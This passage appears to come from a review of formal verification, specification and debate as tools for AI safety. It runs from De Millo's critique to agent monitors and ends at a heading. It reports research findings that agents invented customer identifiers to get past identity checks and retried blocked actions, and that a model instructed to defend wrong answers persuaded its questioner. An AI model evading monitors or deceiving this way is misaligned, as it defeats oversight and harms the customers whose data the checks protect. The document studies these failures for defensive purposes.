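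In their 1979 paper, De Millo and colleagues argue that a proof is valuable only if the specification and the program come from independent sources, because otherwise the same misunderstanding can appear in both. This less well-known point has become more important now that an AI system can read existing code and write a specification for it in minutes. If the code gives a discount to the wrong customers, the specification may require that too, and the proof will succeed.

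They also warn that people who believe a system can't fail tend to remove its safeguards. The designers of Euclid, a programming language intended for verified programs, made no special provision for handling run-time errors because they expected verified programs to have none. This is an argument against overconfidence, and developers can respond by keeping the safeguards.

At an online event in 2021, De Millo and Lipton returned to the paper with a moderator who agreed with them. The blog post *I went to the "debate" about Program Verif and the Lipton-Demillo-Perlis paper* (2021) judged that the paper's points had survived. The claims about specifications, and the claim that a good proof should teach its readers something, have lasted better than the other claims about proofs. Kevin Buzzard supports the claim about teaching when he says mathematicians learned essentially nothing about Fermat's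 Last Theorem from the AI-written version of its proof. In software, what a proof teaches matters when an engineer has to decide what will happen in a situation the specification does not cover.

### Concepts that no definition settles

Even careful readers may be unable to define the words in a requirement exactly, because words have what the philosopher Friedrich Waismann called *open texture* in his 1945 paper *Verifiability*. He imagined a creature that looked and behaved like a cat but later grew to a gigantic size. The ordinary meaning of "cat" doesn't settle whether the creature is still a cat, because nobody had such a case in mind when using the word.

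Waismann distinguished open texture from vagueness. "Heap" is vague, but people could fix that by agreeing that a heap needs at least 1,000 grains. "Cat" has open texture, so a more exact definition would settle the cases its writers thought of and leave others open.

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart applied the idea to rules, using the example of a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule clearly covers cars, but whether it covers bicycles, roller skates or toy cars is less clear. Lon Fuller, one of Hart's critics, asked about a Second World War truck that local people want to put on a pedestal as a memorial. The truck is plainly a vehicle, but the people who made the rule were probably not trying to keep out memorials.

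Suppose a programmer defines a vehicle as a machine with wheels and a motor. This definition covers the memorial and electric wheelchairs, but not a horse and cart. The programmer could add an exception for each, but then a new case would come up, such as a delivery robot that walks on legs.

The argument proves that a formal definition of such a concept will probably disagree with people's considered judgement in some possible case, but not that such cases will be common. It also has little force for concepts that a definition creates, such as "in ascending order", although mathematicians can take a long time to reach such a definition. De Millo and colleagues note that mathematicians kept reformulating Euler's formula for almost 200 years. The formula, $V-E+F=2$, relates the numbers of corners ($V$), edges ($E$) and faces ($F$) of a solid. It holds for a cube ($8-12+6=2$) but fails for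 a square picture frame with mitred corners ($16-32+16=0$), so mathematicians had to decide whether the frame counted as the kind of solid they meant.

However, a specification can use a stricter condition that is easy to check instead of capturing the whole concept. A gate 80 cm wide keeps out every car without anyone having to define "vehicle". Similarly, a specification for an AI system might forbid all network access instead of defining a harmful message.

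Such rules have drawbacks. The gate, for example, also keeps out ambulances. If mistakes in both directions are serious, designers can write exact rules for the clear cases and refer the rest to a person. Hart thought law works roughly like this, with rules settling ordinary cases and courts deciding hard ones. But somebody has to write the rule that separates clear cases from hard ones, and that rule can misclassify a new kind of case, just as the gate would fail to stop a drone.

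### Objectives that leave something out

People also leave out requirements they could easily have stated. Smith imagines ordering refrigerators under a contract that requires an internal temperature of 3 to 6°C, a volume of half a cubic metre, at most 200 watts of power and a manufacturing cost below $100. The contract doesn't require the refrigerator to be quiet or sturdy, or forbid it to fire projectiles when somebody opens the door. It would also count a good refrigerator as faulty if a customer put a switched-on toaster inside. Real contracts work despite such gaps because people read them with common sense.

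Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield develop this comparison in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018). Economists call a contract *incomplete* if it does not specify what each party should do in every possible situation. Almost all contracts are incomplete, because people can't foresee everything, writing extra clauses costs money, and courts can't observe everything the parties care about. An employee hired to carry boxes across a room will walk around a vase, even though the contract doesn't mention vases. The employee knows the customs and laws that fill the gaps. A robot that receives reward only for moving boxes may knock the vase over.

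In *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell study an AI system whose objective omits something a person cares about. The person cares about several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. Each attribute has a lowest possible level, and resources are limited, so reducing one attribute frees resources for others. The system's objective increases with some of these attributes but omits at least one. They prove that if the system keeps improving its objective until it settles in some state, every omitted attribute will be at its lowest level.

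A system that has finished optimising will have reduced every omitted attribute to its lowest level, because otherwise it could reduce one further and use the freed resources to increase a listed attribute. The person's loss has no limit if their welfare falls without limit as any attribute approaches its minimum.

To see how this works with two attributes, suppose an AI agent has ten hours to carry out a study. It spends $x$ hours finding results and $y$ hours checking them, with $x+y\le 10$. The study's value to the user is

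$$U=\ln x+\ln y,$$

but the developers reward only the number of results, which grows with $x$. The agent begins with a plan that uses four of the ten hours, and then keeps changing the plan to increase its reward.

| Hours finding results ($x$) | Hours checking them ($y$) | Value to the user ($U$) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.39 |
| 8 | 2 | 2.77 |
| 9 | 1 | 2.20 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | −0.01 |
| 9.999 | 0.001 | −4.61 |

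The best plan for the user is five hours on results and five on checking, with a value of 3.22. At first the agent uses spare time, so the reward and the user's value rise together. A developer who looked only at this stage would think the objective was good. Once the spare time runs out, every extra minute spent on results comes from checking, and the user's value eventually falls without limit.

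The theorem assumes that the objective omits something, and the comparison with contracts explains why this is likely. It also assumes that the system keeps maximising. A pass-or-fail specification gives the system no reason to optimise further once its output passes. If the developers required only five hours of work on results, the agent would have no reason to cut its checking time to zero, though it would have no reason to preserve that time either. If they also rewarded the agent for finishing quickly, it would again have a reason to skip the checks.

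Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest two remedies. One is to stop the system from changing attributes that its objective doesn't mention. In the example, this would keep checking at two hours and stop the agent at the plan worth 2.77. But the system would need a way to track attributes that nobody listed. The other is to let people revise the objective during the work, which helps if they notice the problem before the damage is done.

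### What no verifier can decide

The remaining argument applies even if people can state exactly what they want. Henry Rice proved in 1953 that no program can decide for every program whether that program has a given property of behaviour, unless all programs have the property or none do.

For example, no program can always tell whether another program sorts lists. Suppose such a checker existed. For any program $P$ and any input, we could write a new program that runs $P$ on that input, ignores the result, and then sorts its own list correctly. The new program sorts lists if $P$ stops on that input, and otherwise never reaches the sorting step. The checker could therefore tell whether any program stops on any input, which Alan Turing proved in 1936 to be impossible for a program.

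Rice's theorem rules out a checker that is right about every program, but developers don't need one. They can write programs so that they are easy to prove correct, and refuse to run any program that comes without a proof. The checker then only has to report "proved" or "not proved". It will reject some programs that work, but accept none that violate the specification. Lean already does something similar by requiring a proof that a function always finishes before its definition can be used in other proofs. The short proof by induction for the sorting program is valid whatever Rice's theorem implies about other programs.

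This reply helps less with neural networks, because developers do not write them with a proof in mind. In practice, the main obstacles to verifying a network are that it has far too many possible inputs to check and that nobody has a full specification of good behaviour. Rice's theorem is a lesser obstacle, because a network of fixed size that runs for a fixed number of steps always stops, so someone with enough time could in principle check every input.

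Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, apply a related argument to AI. They define a system as *safe* if it never makes a false claim, though it may answer "don't know". It is *trusted* if people assume it is safe. It counts as AGI if it has some chance of solving every problem a person can provably solve. They prove that no system can have all three properties.

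In the simplest version of the proof, a program runs an AI system, $A$, to determine whether the program itself always stops. If $A$ answers yes, the program runs for ever. If $A$ gives any other answer, the program stops immediately. A safe $A$ can't answer yes, because the answer would then be false, so the program stops. Anyone who assumes that $A$ is safe can prove that it stops, but $A$ can never give the right answer. Panigrahy and Sharan also prove similar results for planning problems, and for systems that give probabilities and need only be right about as often as they predict.

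The person does better than $A$ only by assuming that $A$ is safe. A second AI system that made the same assumption could also solve the problem, but it would fail on a program built around itself. Each system fails on at least one contrived program, and one failure is enough to disqualify a system under this strict definition of AGI. Panigrahy and Sharan say that looser definitions, which may suit many practical uses, could allow a system to be safe, trusted and generally capable at once. Their theorem doesn't show that any program people want to use is beyond proof.

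Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, makes a broader claim about policies for AI behaviour. The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a text $x$, written $K(x)$, is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A million zeros have low complexity, and a million random digits almost certainly have high complexity. Hasan proves that, for any verifier that proves only true statements, there is a threshold above which it can't prove any statement of the form

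$$x \text{ complies with the policy, and } K(x)>n.$$

If the verifier could prove one of these statements, a short program could search through the verifier's possible proofs until it found such a proof, and then print the $x$ in the statement. The program would need only some fixed code and the number $n$, which takes about $\log n$ digits to write. So $x$ would have a description much shorter than $n$, which contradicts the proved statement.

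The theorem doesn't support Hasan's conclusion that no verifier can certify all compliant behaviour above a given complexity. It concerns the two-part statement that an output complies and that its complexity exceeds the threshold. The verifier can't prove the second part, as Gregory Chaitin showed in 1974. Suppose the policy is only that an output written in 0s and 1s must begin with 0. Half of all possible outputs comply, and most of them are highly complex, but a verifier can confirm that any one of them complies by reading its first digit.

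Some policies do have compliant cases that a given verifier can't prove. One such policy is that a program must never stop, as has been known since Gödel and Turing. Hasan recommends attaching a proof to each output, as supporters of machine-checked proof also want, but that would be impossible for any output whose compliance was unprovable.

### The same arguments applied to debate

Debate protocols are formal too, so some of these arguments also apply to them. A theorem about debate describes debaters with certain abilities and a judge modelled as a human-judgement oracle. By Smith's argument, the theorem is no evidence that real debaters and judges are like this. The judge may read only one step of a million-step argument, so no human reads most of it. Debate protocols also reject some true claims because the honest debater has no suitable argument for them.

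But nobody has to define "vehicle" or "fair comparison" before a debate starts. If the truck on the pedestal comes up, one side can explain what the rule was for, and the judge can decide whether it applies to that truck. Open texture is therefore less of a problem for debate than for a specification. The judge can also use facts that nobody thought to put in a model. At Thule, one such fact was that Khrushchev was in New York.

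Omitted requirements matter less for a similar reason. In the ten-hour study example, an opponent could point out that the agent spent four seconds checking its results, even if nobody had listed checking as a requirement. The opponent will do this only if it expects to win that way, which depends on the judge caring about the omission once it is pointed out.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem can still apply, because debate training rewards the verdict, so its objective omits anything people care about that never affects the verdict. In the debate about the unsafe bridge, for example, Alice faced no penalty for hinting at neglected maintenance, because nobody was judging the cause.

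In return, debate depends more heavily than formal verification on people judging well. Reviewers can misunderstand a specification, but they can read it before anyone uses it, and a correction applies to every later proof. If ten reviewers each have an independent 30% chance of noticing a fault, at least one will notice it about 97% of the time. But if they all share an assumption, such as that only missiles will reflect the radar signal, their chances are not independent. They may all miss the fault, and every proof will then rely on the faulty specification.

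Each debate requires new judgements, so a debater in training has many chances to learn which kinds of question judges tend to get wrong.

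## The case for combining proof with argued judgement

Supporters of combining the two methods want to use proof for whatever people can state exactly and argument for the rest, including whether the exact statement is the right one. Their case is stronger now that AI systems can write many proofs with little effort, because most of the remaining risk lies in the assumptions behind those proofs. In the 2026 thesis for the Safeguarded AI programme, Ammann argues that as proving scales up, trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", so people need to audit those carefully.

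The programme therefore funds work on human review as well as on proof. Elicitation tools would help people work out what they want and express knowledge that is hard to put into words or spread across several people. Auditing tools would show reviewers edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions. In an earlier description of this work, ARIA also mentions AI assistants that help people review specifications and spot-check samples of a system's behaviour.

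Other tools would monitor whether the world still fits the model. In the draining tank example, the model implies that the water level rises about 10 times in half an hour. If a pump fault made rises as likely as falls, operators would see about 15 rises. They would usually have time to investigate, because a faulty tank that did overflow would take more than four hours on average to do so.

Some of the questions are not technical, such as how high a probability of harm is acceptable. The answer depends on who bears the risk, and Ammann wants the people affected to deliberate and bargain over it.

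These are still plans, and reviewing specifications is hard work. *Specification Engineering*, by Chechik, Kang and colleagues, reports on a September 2025 seminar at which researchers noted that their field has no shared definition of a good specification. One participant, Pamela Zave, had built a formal model of network architecture in which 62% of the code only checked that the model was valid.

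### From a request to a specification

Suppose someone asks an AI system to remove duplicates from the list [1, 2, 3, 2, 4]. They might want one copy of each number, which gives [1, 2, 3, 4], or they might want to drop every number that appears more than once, which gives [1, 3, 4]. Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, uses this example to introduce *intent formalisation*, the automatic translation of an informal request into specifications that a computer can check. These range from partial to complete:

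- A *test* gives the right output for one input, such as [1, 3, 4] for the list above.
- A *code contract* states a condition that the computer checks whenever the program runs, such as that every number in the output appears exactly once in the input.
- A *logical contract* states a condition for all possible inputs, so someone has to prove that the program meets it.
- A specification in a *domain-specific language*, which is a language for one narrow kind of task, is complete enough for a tool to generate correct code from it. Researchers have used one to produce verified programs that read 20 standard network formats.

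Developers can start with a few tests where a misunderstanding is likely, and add more only where errors would be serious. The TiCoder system finds such tests by having a model write several candidate programs and searching for inputs that give different outputs. If the user requests a program that finds the elements two lists share, TiCoder might show the user a test in which [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3] give [2, 2]. If the user rejects the test, TiCoder discards the programs that keep repeats. In a study of 15 professional developers, participants correctly evaluated 84% of AI-written code with TiCoder, compared with 40% without it.

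The study was small and used short benchmark problems. TiCoder also can't reveal a misunderstanding reflected in all the candidate programs, because their outputs won't differ on it.

### Scoring a specification

Lahiri points out that only the user can say whether a specification is right. *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026) notes that ordinary verification offers little help in judging this.

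Researchers can still score a specification on examples whose right answers they know. In Lahiri's scheme, a specification is *sound* if it accepts the right output for every example. Its *completeness* is the share of wrong outputs it rejects, and these wrong outputs are made by altering right ones.

One specification Lahiri scored was for a program that finds the elements two lists share. GPT-4 had written it, and expert reviewers had labelled it "strong". It required every element of the output to appear in both lists, with no duplicates in the output. The corrected version also requires the output to include every shared element. The table shows how the two versions treat some possible outputs for the lists [1, 2, 3] and [2, 3, 4].

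| Output | Original specification | Corrected specification |
|---|---|---|
| [2, 3] (right) | accepts | accepts |
| [2, 3, 4] | rejects | rejects |
| [2, 2, 3] | rejects | rejects |
| [2] | accepts | rejects |
| [ ] | accepts | rejects |

Both versions of the specification are sound on this example. The original rejects two of the four wrong outputs, so its completeness is 50%, while the corrected version scores 100%. A program that always returned an empty list would meet the original specification.

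The score depends on which wrong outputs the researchers try. If they had tried only [2, 3, 4] and [2, 2, 3], the original would also have scored 100%. Lahiri therefore wants the altered outputs to resemble mistakes that people and AI systems make.

### Attacking a specification

A critic can search directly for bad behaviour that a specification allows. An example in *Spec-Harness* (2026) shows how this could work. A function should swap the case of a letter, so that "b" becomes "B" and "B" becomes "b", and return any other character unchanged. A language model wrote a specification that required only that a lowercase letter produce some capital letter, and a verifier confirmed that the function met it.

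A critic could attack the specification by submitting a program that returns "A" for every input. The program meets the specification, because "A" is a capital letter and the specification does not restrict the output for other inputs. A judge only needs to see that the program turns "b" into "A" and say whether the user wanted that. The defender would have to require the output to be the capital form of the input letter. The critic could then point out that a program meeting the revised specification may still turn "B" into "A", and the defender would have to add a clause about capital inputs.

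The specification was also too strict about which inputs it covered. It excluded characters such as "+", so a program could do anything with inputs containing them and still count as verified. The critic would show the judge an excluded input that the user wants the function to handle.

The judge's task in this debate is unusually easy. The critic may need ingenuity to find the bad program, but a proof checker can confirm that the program meets the specification, and the user can recognise the unwanted behaviour without reading any logic. *VeriScale* (2026) automates the critic's part by having a model write programs that exploit gaps in a specification. Their wrong outputs become test cases for other specifications. Obviously wrong outputs are less useful, because even a badly flawed specification usually rejects them.

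Counting how many altered programs fail verification is less informative. On one such score, the specification for swapping case got 0.36 and an exact one got 0.94, but *Spec-Harness* reports that an empty one still got 0.09. This was because the verifier failed to prove a range check in one altered program, a failure unrelated to what the specification required. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) also warns that a wrong program may fail because the specification is inconsistent or too strict.

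Chechik and colleagues describe a seminar where a working group strongly rejected using language models for verification, but supported using them to generate and explain possibilities for people to assess. A model that critiques specifications fits that role. The group also suggested cross-checking with different models to keep the specification independent of the code.

A critic still needs to know about the world. At Thule, a critic could have asked what the warning system would do at moonrise, but only if the critic had considered that the Moon reflects radar. The judge also needs to know enough to answer. Another group at the seminar thought language models could help experts find cases they had overlooked, but called it a bad idea for non-experts to build models of a domain this way, because they can't evaluate the suggestions.

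### Conversations as interactive proofs

Some methods give less assurance than a formal proof but more than an unstructured argument. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) analyses a conversation in which a person questions one language model about a fixed claim, with no opposing model. In each round, the person checks a detail the model supplies. They reject the claim as soon as a check fails, and accept it after enough checks pass. The theory sets upper limits on the chance of accepting a false claim and the chance of rejecting a true one.

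Each check must have a known chance of exposing a false claim, however the model answers. Random choices can provide this. Suppose the model claims that $C$ is the product of two matrices, $A$ and $B$:

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix},\quad B=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\1&2\end{pmatrix},\quad C=\begin{pmatrix}4&4\\10&9\end{pmatrix}.$$

The 9 should be an 8. The person picks a random column $t$ of 0s and 1s and compares $A(Bt)$ with $Ct$, which for large matrices takes much less work than multiplying $A$ by $B$. If $t$ is (1, 0), both sides are (4, 10) and the check passes. If $t$ is (0, 1), the sides are (4, 8) and (4, 9), so the check fails. Two of the four possible choices of $t$ expose the error. For any size of matrix, a wrong $C$ fails the check at least half the time.

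The person may also make a mistake in a check, and the model may give an inadequate answer about a true claim. Suppose the person carries out each check correctly with probability at least $c$, and the model answers adequately with probability at least $a$. Then a false claim passes a round with probability at most $1-c/2$, and a true claim passes with probability at least $ac$. For 20-by-20 matrices, Zhang and colleagues assume that $a$ is 0.99 and that $c$ is slightly over 0.99 and falls a little each round. They want to accept at most 5% of false claims and at least 90% of true ones.

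| Rounds | A false claim survives at most | A true claim survives at least |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.4% | 98.2% |
| 2 | 25.4% | 96.4% |
| 3 | 12.8% | 94.7% |
| 4 | 6.5% | 92.9% |
| 5 | 3.3% | 91.1% |

Five rounds meet both targets. Four rounds let through too many false claims, and six lower the guarantee for true claims below 90%. The limit on false claims holds even if the model adapts its answers to earlier rounds. However, Zhang and colleagues chose the values of $a$ and $c$ for illustration, and nobody has tested whether people can do the checks this reliably.

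The method fails when random checks are unlikely to find an error. Suppose the model claims that a conference schedule meets 100 requirements, but the schedule breaks one. A random check has a 1% chance of finding the problem. If people carry out 90% of checks correctly, the claim must pass 332 checks to reach the same 5% target, and a true claim has almost no guarantee of passing that many. Checking all 100 requirements once would be quicker. The matrix check works because one wrong entry affects half of the possible tests. Arguments with stable decompositions have a similar advantage, because a false conclusion requires errors in many places.

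Zhang and colleagues also ran simulations in which a second language model asked the questions, without prescribed checks. On 198 difficult science questions, a model that defended a deliberately wrong answer persuaded the questioner 12 times. It did so 18 times when the researchers also told it that the questioner was a smaller model, but the difference could be due to chance. In a separate simulation with harder questions and no instruction to deceive, the same questioner accepted 32% of the model's wrong first answers unchanged, but only 25% of its right ones. So a questioner that knows too little may gain nothing from a conversation unless its checks have a known chance of finding errors.

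### Critics trained on informal proofs

Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained AI critics to judge mathematical proofs written in ordinary language, which no kernel can check. One model, the verifier, reads a proof, lists its problems and scores it 0, 0.5 or 1. The researchers first rewarded the verifier for matching human experts' scores, so it could still earn the full reward if it correctly gave a bad proof 0 but invented the flaw it cited.

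They closed this loophole by training a *meta-verifier*, which judges whether the problems the verifier reports are real and justify the score. Its training data were criticisms that experts had rated. They then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating, so a verifier that invented a flaw could earn nothing even if its score was right. The average quality of the criticisms rose from 0.85 to 0.96 with no loss of accuracy in the scores, although the meta-verifier itself rated that quality.

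The researchers also trained the proof-writing model to assess its own proofs. The proof's score makes up 76% of the reward and the self-assessment 24%. A worthless proof rated as perfect earns 0, a worthless proof with an accurate description of its flaws earns 0.24, and a correct proof with an accurate assessment earns 1. The model therefore earns more by reporting a mistake it can't fix than by hiding it.

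As the proofs became harder to judge, Shao and colleagues had the verifier criticise each one many times, kept the criticisms that most of the meta-verifier's assessments confirmed, and used the results as new training data. This process replaced human scoring in the last two rounds of training. The final model solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a university competition in which the best human score was 90. Human experts checked these proofs.

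This approach doesn't require translating theorems into a formal language, so it avoids translation errors. But a proof that survives 64 criticisms, the standard the researchers used for their hardest problems, could still contain a mistake that the critics consistently miss. Mathematics is also a favourable case, because experts largely agree on which proofs are valid. Experts would be less likely to give consistent scores for whether a tutoring study made a fair comparison.

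### Estimates instead of proofs

For some questions about safety, a good estimate may be possible when a proof is not. Yoshua Bengio has proposed a guardrail that estimates the probability that an AI agent's next action will cause harm, and blocks the action if the estimate is too high. He wants the estimate to give weight to any plausible theory that fits the available evidence and on which the action is dangerous.

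| Theory | Probability that it is true | Chance of harm if it is true |
|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 0.1% |
| B | 25% | 1% |
| C | 5% | 40% |

A guardrail that relied on the most likely theory would put the chance of harm at 0.1%. The average over all three theories is 2.3%, nearly all of it from theory C. The most cautious guardrail would use the worst plausible theory and report 40%. But if nobody had thought of theory C, even that guardrail would report only 1%. Ammann wants the programme's modelling tools to handle uncertainty that nobody can put a probability on, as well as the ordinary kind, but a tool can represent only the uncertainty that someone has recognised.

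The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, studies *heuristic arguments*, which give reasons for an estimate but leave it open to revision. For example, a researcher can start by presuming that two things are unrelated, then adjust the estimate when someone points out a connection.

For example, we can estimate how often $n$ and $n+2$ are both prime when $n$ is near a million. About one number in 13.8 is prime there, so if the two were unrelated, both would be prime about once in 191 cases. But $n+2$ is odd whenever $n$ is, which raises the estimate to one in 95. Accounting for divisibility by 3 lowers it to one in 127, and doing the same for all larger primes gives about one in 145, which is close to the true frequency.

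The hope is to use similar reasoning to estimate how often a neural network would produce a catastrophic output too rare to show up in tests. The estimates for primes rose and then fell as new considerations came in, so someone could mislead a judge by choosing which considerations to mention. An opponent who can point out missing connections would be useful here too.

### Dividing up the tutoring study

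The AI-run study of a tutoring scheme, based on an example from Li and colleagues, shows how the methods could share a task.

A proof could show that the code computes the estimate in the specification and drops records only under a stated rule, and that the figures in the paper match the code's output. If the agent could analyse the data only through a verified system that logged every analysis, a proof could also show that the log was complete. The specification could then require a stricter significance threshold when the agent examines many subgroups. With 200 subgroups, one standard correction lowers the threshold from 0.05 to 0.05/200, or 0.00025.

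Somebody first has to realise that this requirement is needed. In a debate, an opponent could point to 199 unreported analyses in the log and explain why they undermine the paper's one striking result. If the judge agreed, the developers could add the stricter test to the specification for later studies, and a proof checker could enforce it without another debate.

Debate would also have to cover whether the comparison was fair. For instance, parents who signed their children up for tutoring might also have helped them more at home. The debaters could dispute whether missing records distort the result and whether exam marks are a good measure of what the person who asked for the study cares about.

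If teachers had entered the marks wrongly and no other record existed, neither method would reveal the error. Zhang and colleagues note that checking a claim against a source gives no evidence that the source is correct. A debate could consider whether the scheme would work in other schools next year, but the judge might have no evidence to settle the question. Both methods would also miss a requirement that neither the debaters nor the specification's writers had thought of. Even if everyone agreed about the facts, people would still have to decide whether the improvement in marks was worth the money.

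### Whether the weakest part limits the whole

The main objection to combining the methods is that a conclusion can be no more secure than its weakest part. Suppose the tutoring study is right only if the code is correct, the debate reaches the right verdict and the data are sound. If the proof makes it certain that the code is correct, but the verdict is 90% likely to be right and the data are 95% likely to be sound, the study is at most 90% likely to be right, or at most about 86% if the two risks are independent. A better proof would not raise that limit, and readers might wrongly think the whole study is as certain as the proof.

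Mistakes can also occur in the link between the proof and the debate. The proof might be about an average that the code calls the "adjusted difference", while the debate is about the effect of tutoring, and nobody checks that these are the same. Chechik and colleagues report that researchers are still working out how to combine partial guarantees about components into an argument about a whole system.

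Supporters can reply that proof makes the assessment of a whole study more reliable by leaving the judge fewer points to get right. Suppose a study raises 40 points and the judge has a 99% chance of being right about each, independently. The chance of being right about all 40 is 67%. If proof settles 30 of them, the judge has about a 90% chance of being right about all 10 remaining points, despite being no more accurate on any one of them.

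Repeating a check can also strengthen a weak part. In the matrix example, each round missed up to half of the false claims, but five rounds together missed at most 3.3%. This works only if each check's chance of finding an error stays the same whatever happened in earlier rounds, so asking five judges who share a misconception would add little to asking one.

The gain from combining proof with argued judgement also depends on which points proof settles. If the judge would have got the 30 proved points right anyway, and most of the risk lies in the other 10, the gain is small. A small gain is likely if Nancy Leveson is right to blame software accidents on unsafe requirements. The gain is larger for tasks in which people can specify the points where serious mistakes are likely.

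## Which real tasks can be given a formal specification

What proof can contribute depends on how much of a real task people can specify. Sorting is unusually easy to specify because its inputs and outputs are already mathematical objects. Business software is the next case. People have specified a good deal of it, and what they left out is easy to see.

### A restaurant's payment system

In *Can Code Specify a System Precisely Enough to Formally Verify It?*, Dubray (2026) audited the card-payment software he had built for his restaurant. The software has to keep a till, a card terminal and a payment company's computers in agreement. The till can't communicate with the terminal directly, so it checks with the payment company's computers every two seconds to see whether the customer has paid. Meanwhile, the customer may tap a card, a member of staff may cancel, and messages may get lost.

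Working with Claude models, Dubray wrote a formal model of the software and its surroundings in about 530 lines. He then stated rules that must hold in every situation the model allows. The rule against lost charges forbids any state in which

$$\text{charged}\;\wedge\;(\text{declined}\vee\text{cancelled})\;\wedge\;\neg\,\text{recorded}\;\wedge\;\neg\,\text{noted}.$$

This rule is broken if the payment company has taken the money but the till shows the payment as declined or cancelled, has no record of it, and has left no note that would let a later check find it. A *model checker*, a program that explores every state a model can reach, then tested the rules. The original model had at most 103 states, so this took less than a second.

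The rules held for the faults that the software already handled, such as lost messages. But each of five further events broke a rule, and the audit found seven gaps in all. The most serious one needed no fault, only bad timing:

1. A member of staff starts a card payment and cancels it at once.
2. The payment company has not yet created the charge, so the terminal finds nothing to cancel.
3. The payment company creates the charge, and the customer taps a card.
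4. The customer has paid, but the till shows the payment as cancelled and has no note of the charge.

In test runs, the software also accepted $16.80 for a $21.80 order and marked the order as paid. The first repair removed the original failures but introduced a new mistake, which was found by checking the repaired model and fixed in a second version. The audit took about a day of mostly automated work.

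Dubray obtained a second result outside the model, by sending a repeated payment request to the payment company's own test server. The software expected the reply to give the original charge's number in a particular field, but the real reply gave it only inside a web link and a sentence of text, so the code for recovering from repeated requests could never work. The model checker could not find this because the audit relied on an emulator of the payment company that contained the same misreading as the software. De Millo and colleagues wanted the program and its specification to come from independent sources, and the same reasoning applies to a model of the program's surroundings.

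*HoldSpec* (2026), a machine-checked model of how shops reserve money on a card and later take or release it, has a similar limit. The researchers didn't own the payment company's system, so they could only test it from outside. Developers who own both sides can also compare records of the running system with its specification. According to *HoldSpec*, one team found six bugs this way.

Dubray also asked seven AI models from two companies to write specifications from the software's source code, and scored the models on how many of 101 recorded steps their specifications reproduced. The form of the specification mattered more than the language it was written in. Models scored between 88% and 100% when they only had to write a function that takes the current state and an action and returns the next state. The weakest Claude model scored 96% this way but zero when it had to use a more elaborate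 programming pattern, because none of its specifications would run.

A perfect score on this test means the specification describes what the program does. The recorded steps included runs in which the program had mishandled payments, so a perfect specification had to reproduce those mistakes. A model could not learn what the owner wanted by reading the code. For example, an early version of the repair automatically refunded customers who had paid only part of a bill. Dubray, the owner, rejected this because the till has no separate refund permissions for each employee, so automatic refunds would have let every employee issue refunds. He notes that formal methods could not have identified the rule against automatic refunds.

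Other requirements were the owner's choices. The software treats an overpayment as a tip. Dubray accepts that the software can lose track of a charge if it crashes at the wrong moment, because staff are present and bills are small. The rule against double charging holds only if staff never recharge an order that the screen shows as paid. He did not check that the software eventually resolves every charge it has noted. The model leaves out split payments and restaurants with several terminals.

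This is one small system, and its owner audited it using models from the family that wrote its code, though most of the findings are unfavourable to his own work. The system also suited the method, because its code already contained an explicit table of states and permitted moves between them. Most business software scatters this logic across many functions, and Dubray leaves open whether the method would work there.

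### AI agents that use tools

When an AI agent acts through software, for example to change airline bookings, each action is a command with named inputs. People can therefore write exact rules about sequences of actions. Suppose the agent takes actions $a_1, a_2, \dots, a_n$ and must verify a customer's identity before reading that customer's data:

$$\text{if } a_i=\text{read}(c),\ \text{ then } a_j=\text{verify}(c)\ \text{ for some } j<i.$$

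The $c$ has to appear in both places. If the rule only required the agent to verify some customer before reading any data, the agent could verify one customer and then read another's data. Even the full rule doesn't require $c$ to be the person who is asking.

One way to write such rules is to have a model translate them from ordinary language. Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, reviewed 38 studies on specifying, checking and enforcing safety rules for agents, and concluded that specification is the bottleneck. In one benchmark, GPT-4o translated descriptions of planning tasks into a formal planning language. Of its translations, 96.1% followed the language's grammar but only 24.8% meant the same as the original, so about 71% were grammatical but wrong. For example, if the request was to put block A on B and B on C, but the translation required only A on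 B, a planner could prove that its plan reached the stated goal even though it left B on the table.

The best specially trained model in that benchmark was right 34.2% of the time. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and current models would probably do much better, so these figures are weak evidence of how often translation fails today. They do show that correct grammar is a poor guide to whether a translation has the right meaning. Dantas and colleagues give the figures their lowest certainty rating because they come from a single benchmark.

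Even a correct rule may not produce the result people want. In *The Verifier Tax* (2026), Dantas and colleagues studied a monitor that checked each action an agent proposed in simulated customer-service tasks and blocked those that broke the rules. They report that the monitor stopped up to 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings fewer than 5% of tasks ended both safely and correctly. The agents invented customer identifiers to get past identity checks, and tried another approach when the monitor blocked one.

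*The Verifier Tax* separates safe success from unsafe success and failure, which a count of blocked actions would not do. An agent can reduce its rate of harmful actions to zero by declining everything, as *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) points out, so a useful specification must also define what it means to finish the task. Researchers can measure completion on a benchmark because someone has already decided how the records should look at the end of each task, but a real customer who asks an agent to "sort out my trip" usually hasn't made that decision.

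This drawback may be avoidable. The experiment used two fairly small open-weight models, and nobody has replicated its exact figures. Dantas and colleagues also describe Agent-C, a system that makes a model generate a permitted action instead of a forbidden one. With it, GPT-5's compliance rose from 83.7% to 100%, and its task-completion score from 66.1% to 70.6%.

People also know how to specify a rule against the invented identifiers. A monitor could check each identifier against the company's records, but none of the seven systems that Dantas and colleagues compared on this point fully did so. Long tasks are harder to deal with. Existing verified systems handle plans of 5 to 30 actions, while an agent repairing a large program may take hundreds and choose each one in response to the last.

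### Recognising a pedestrian

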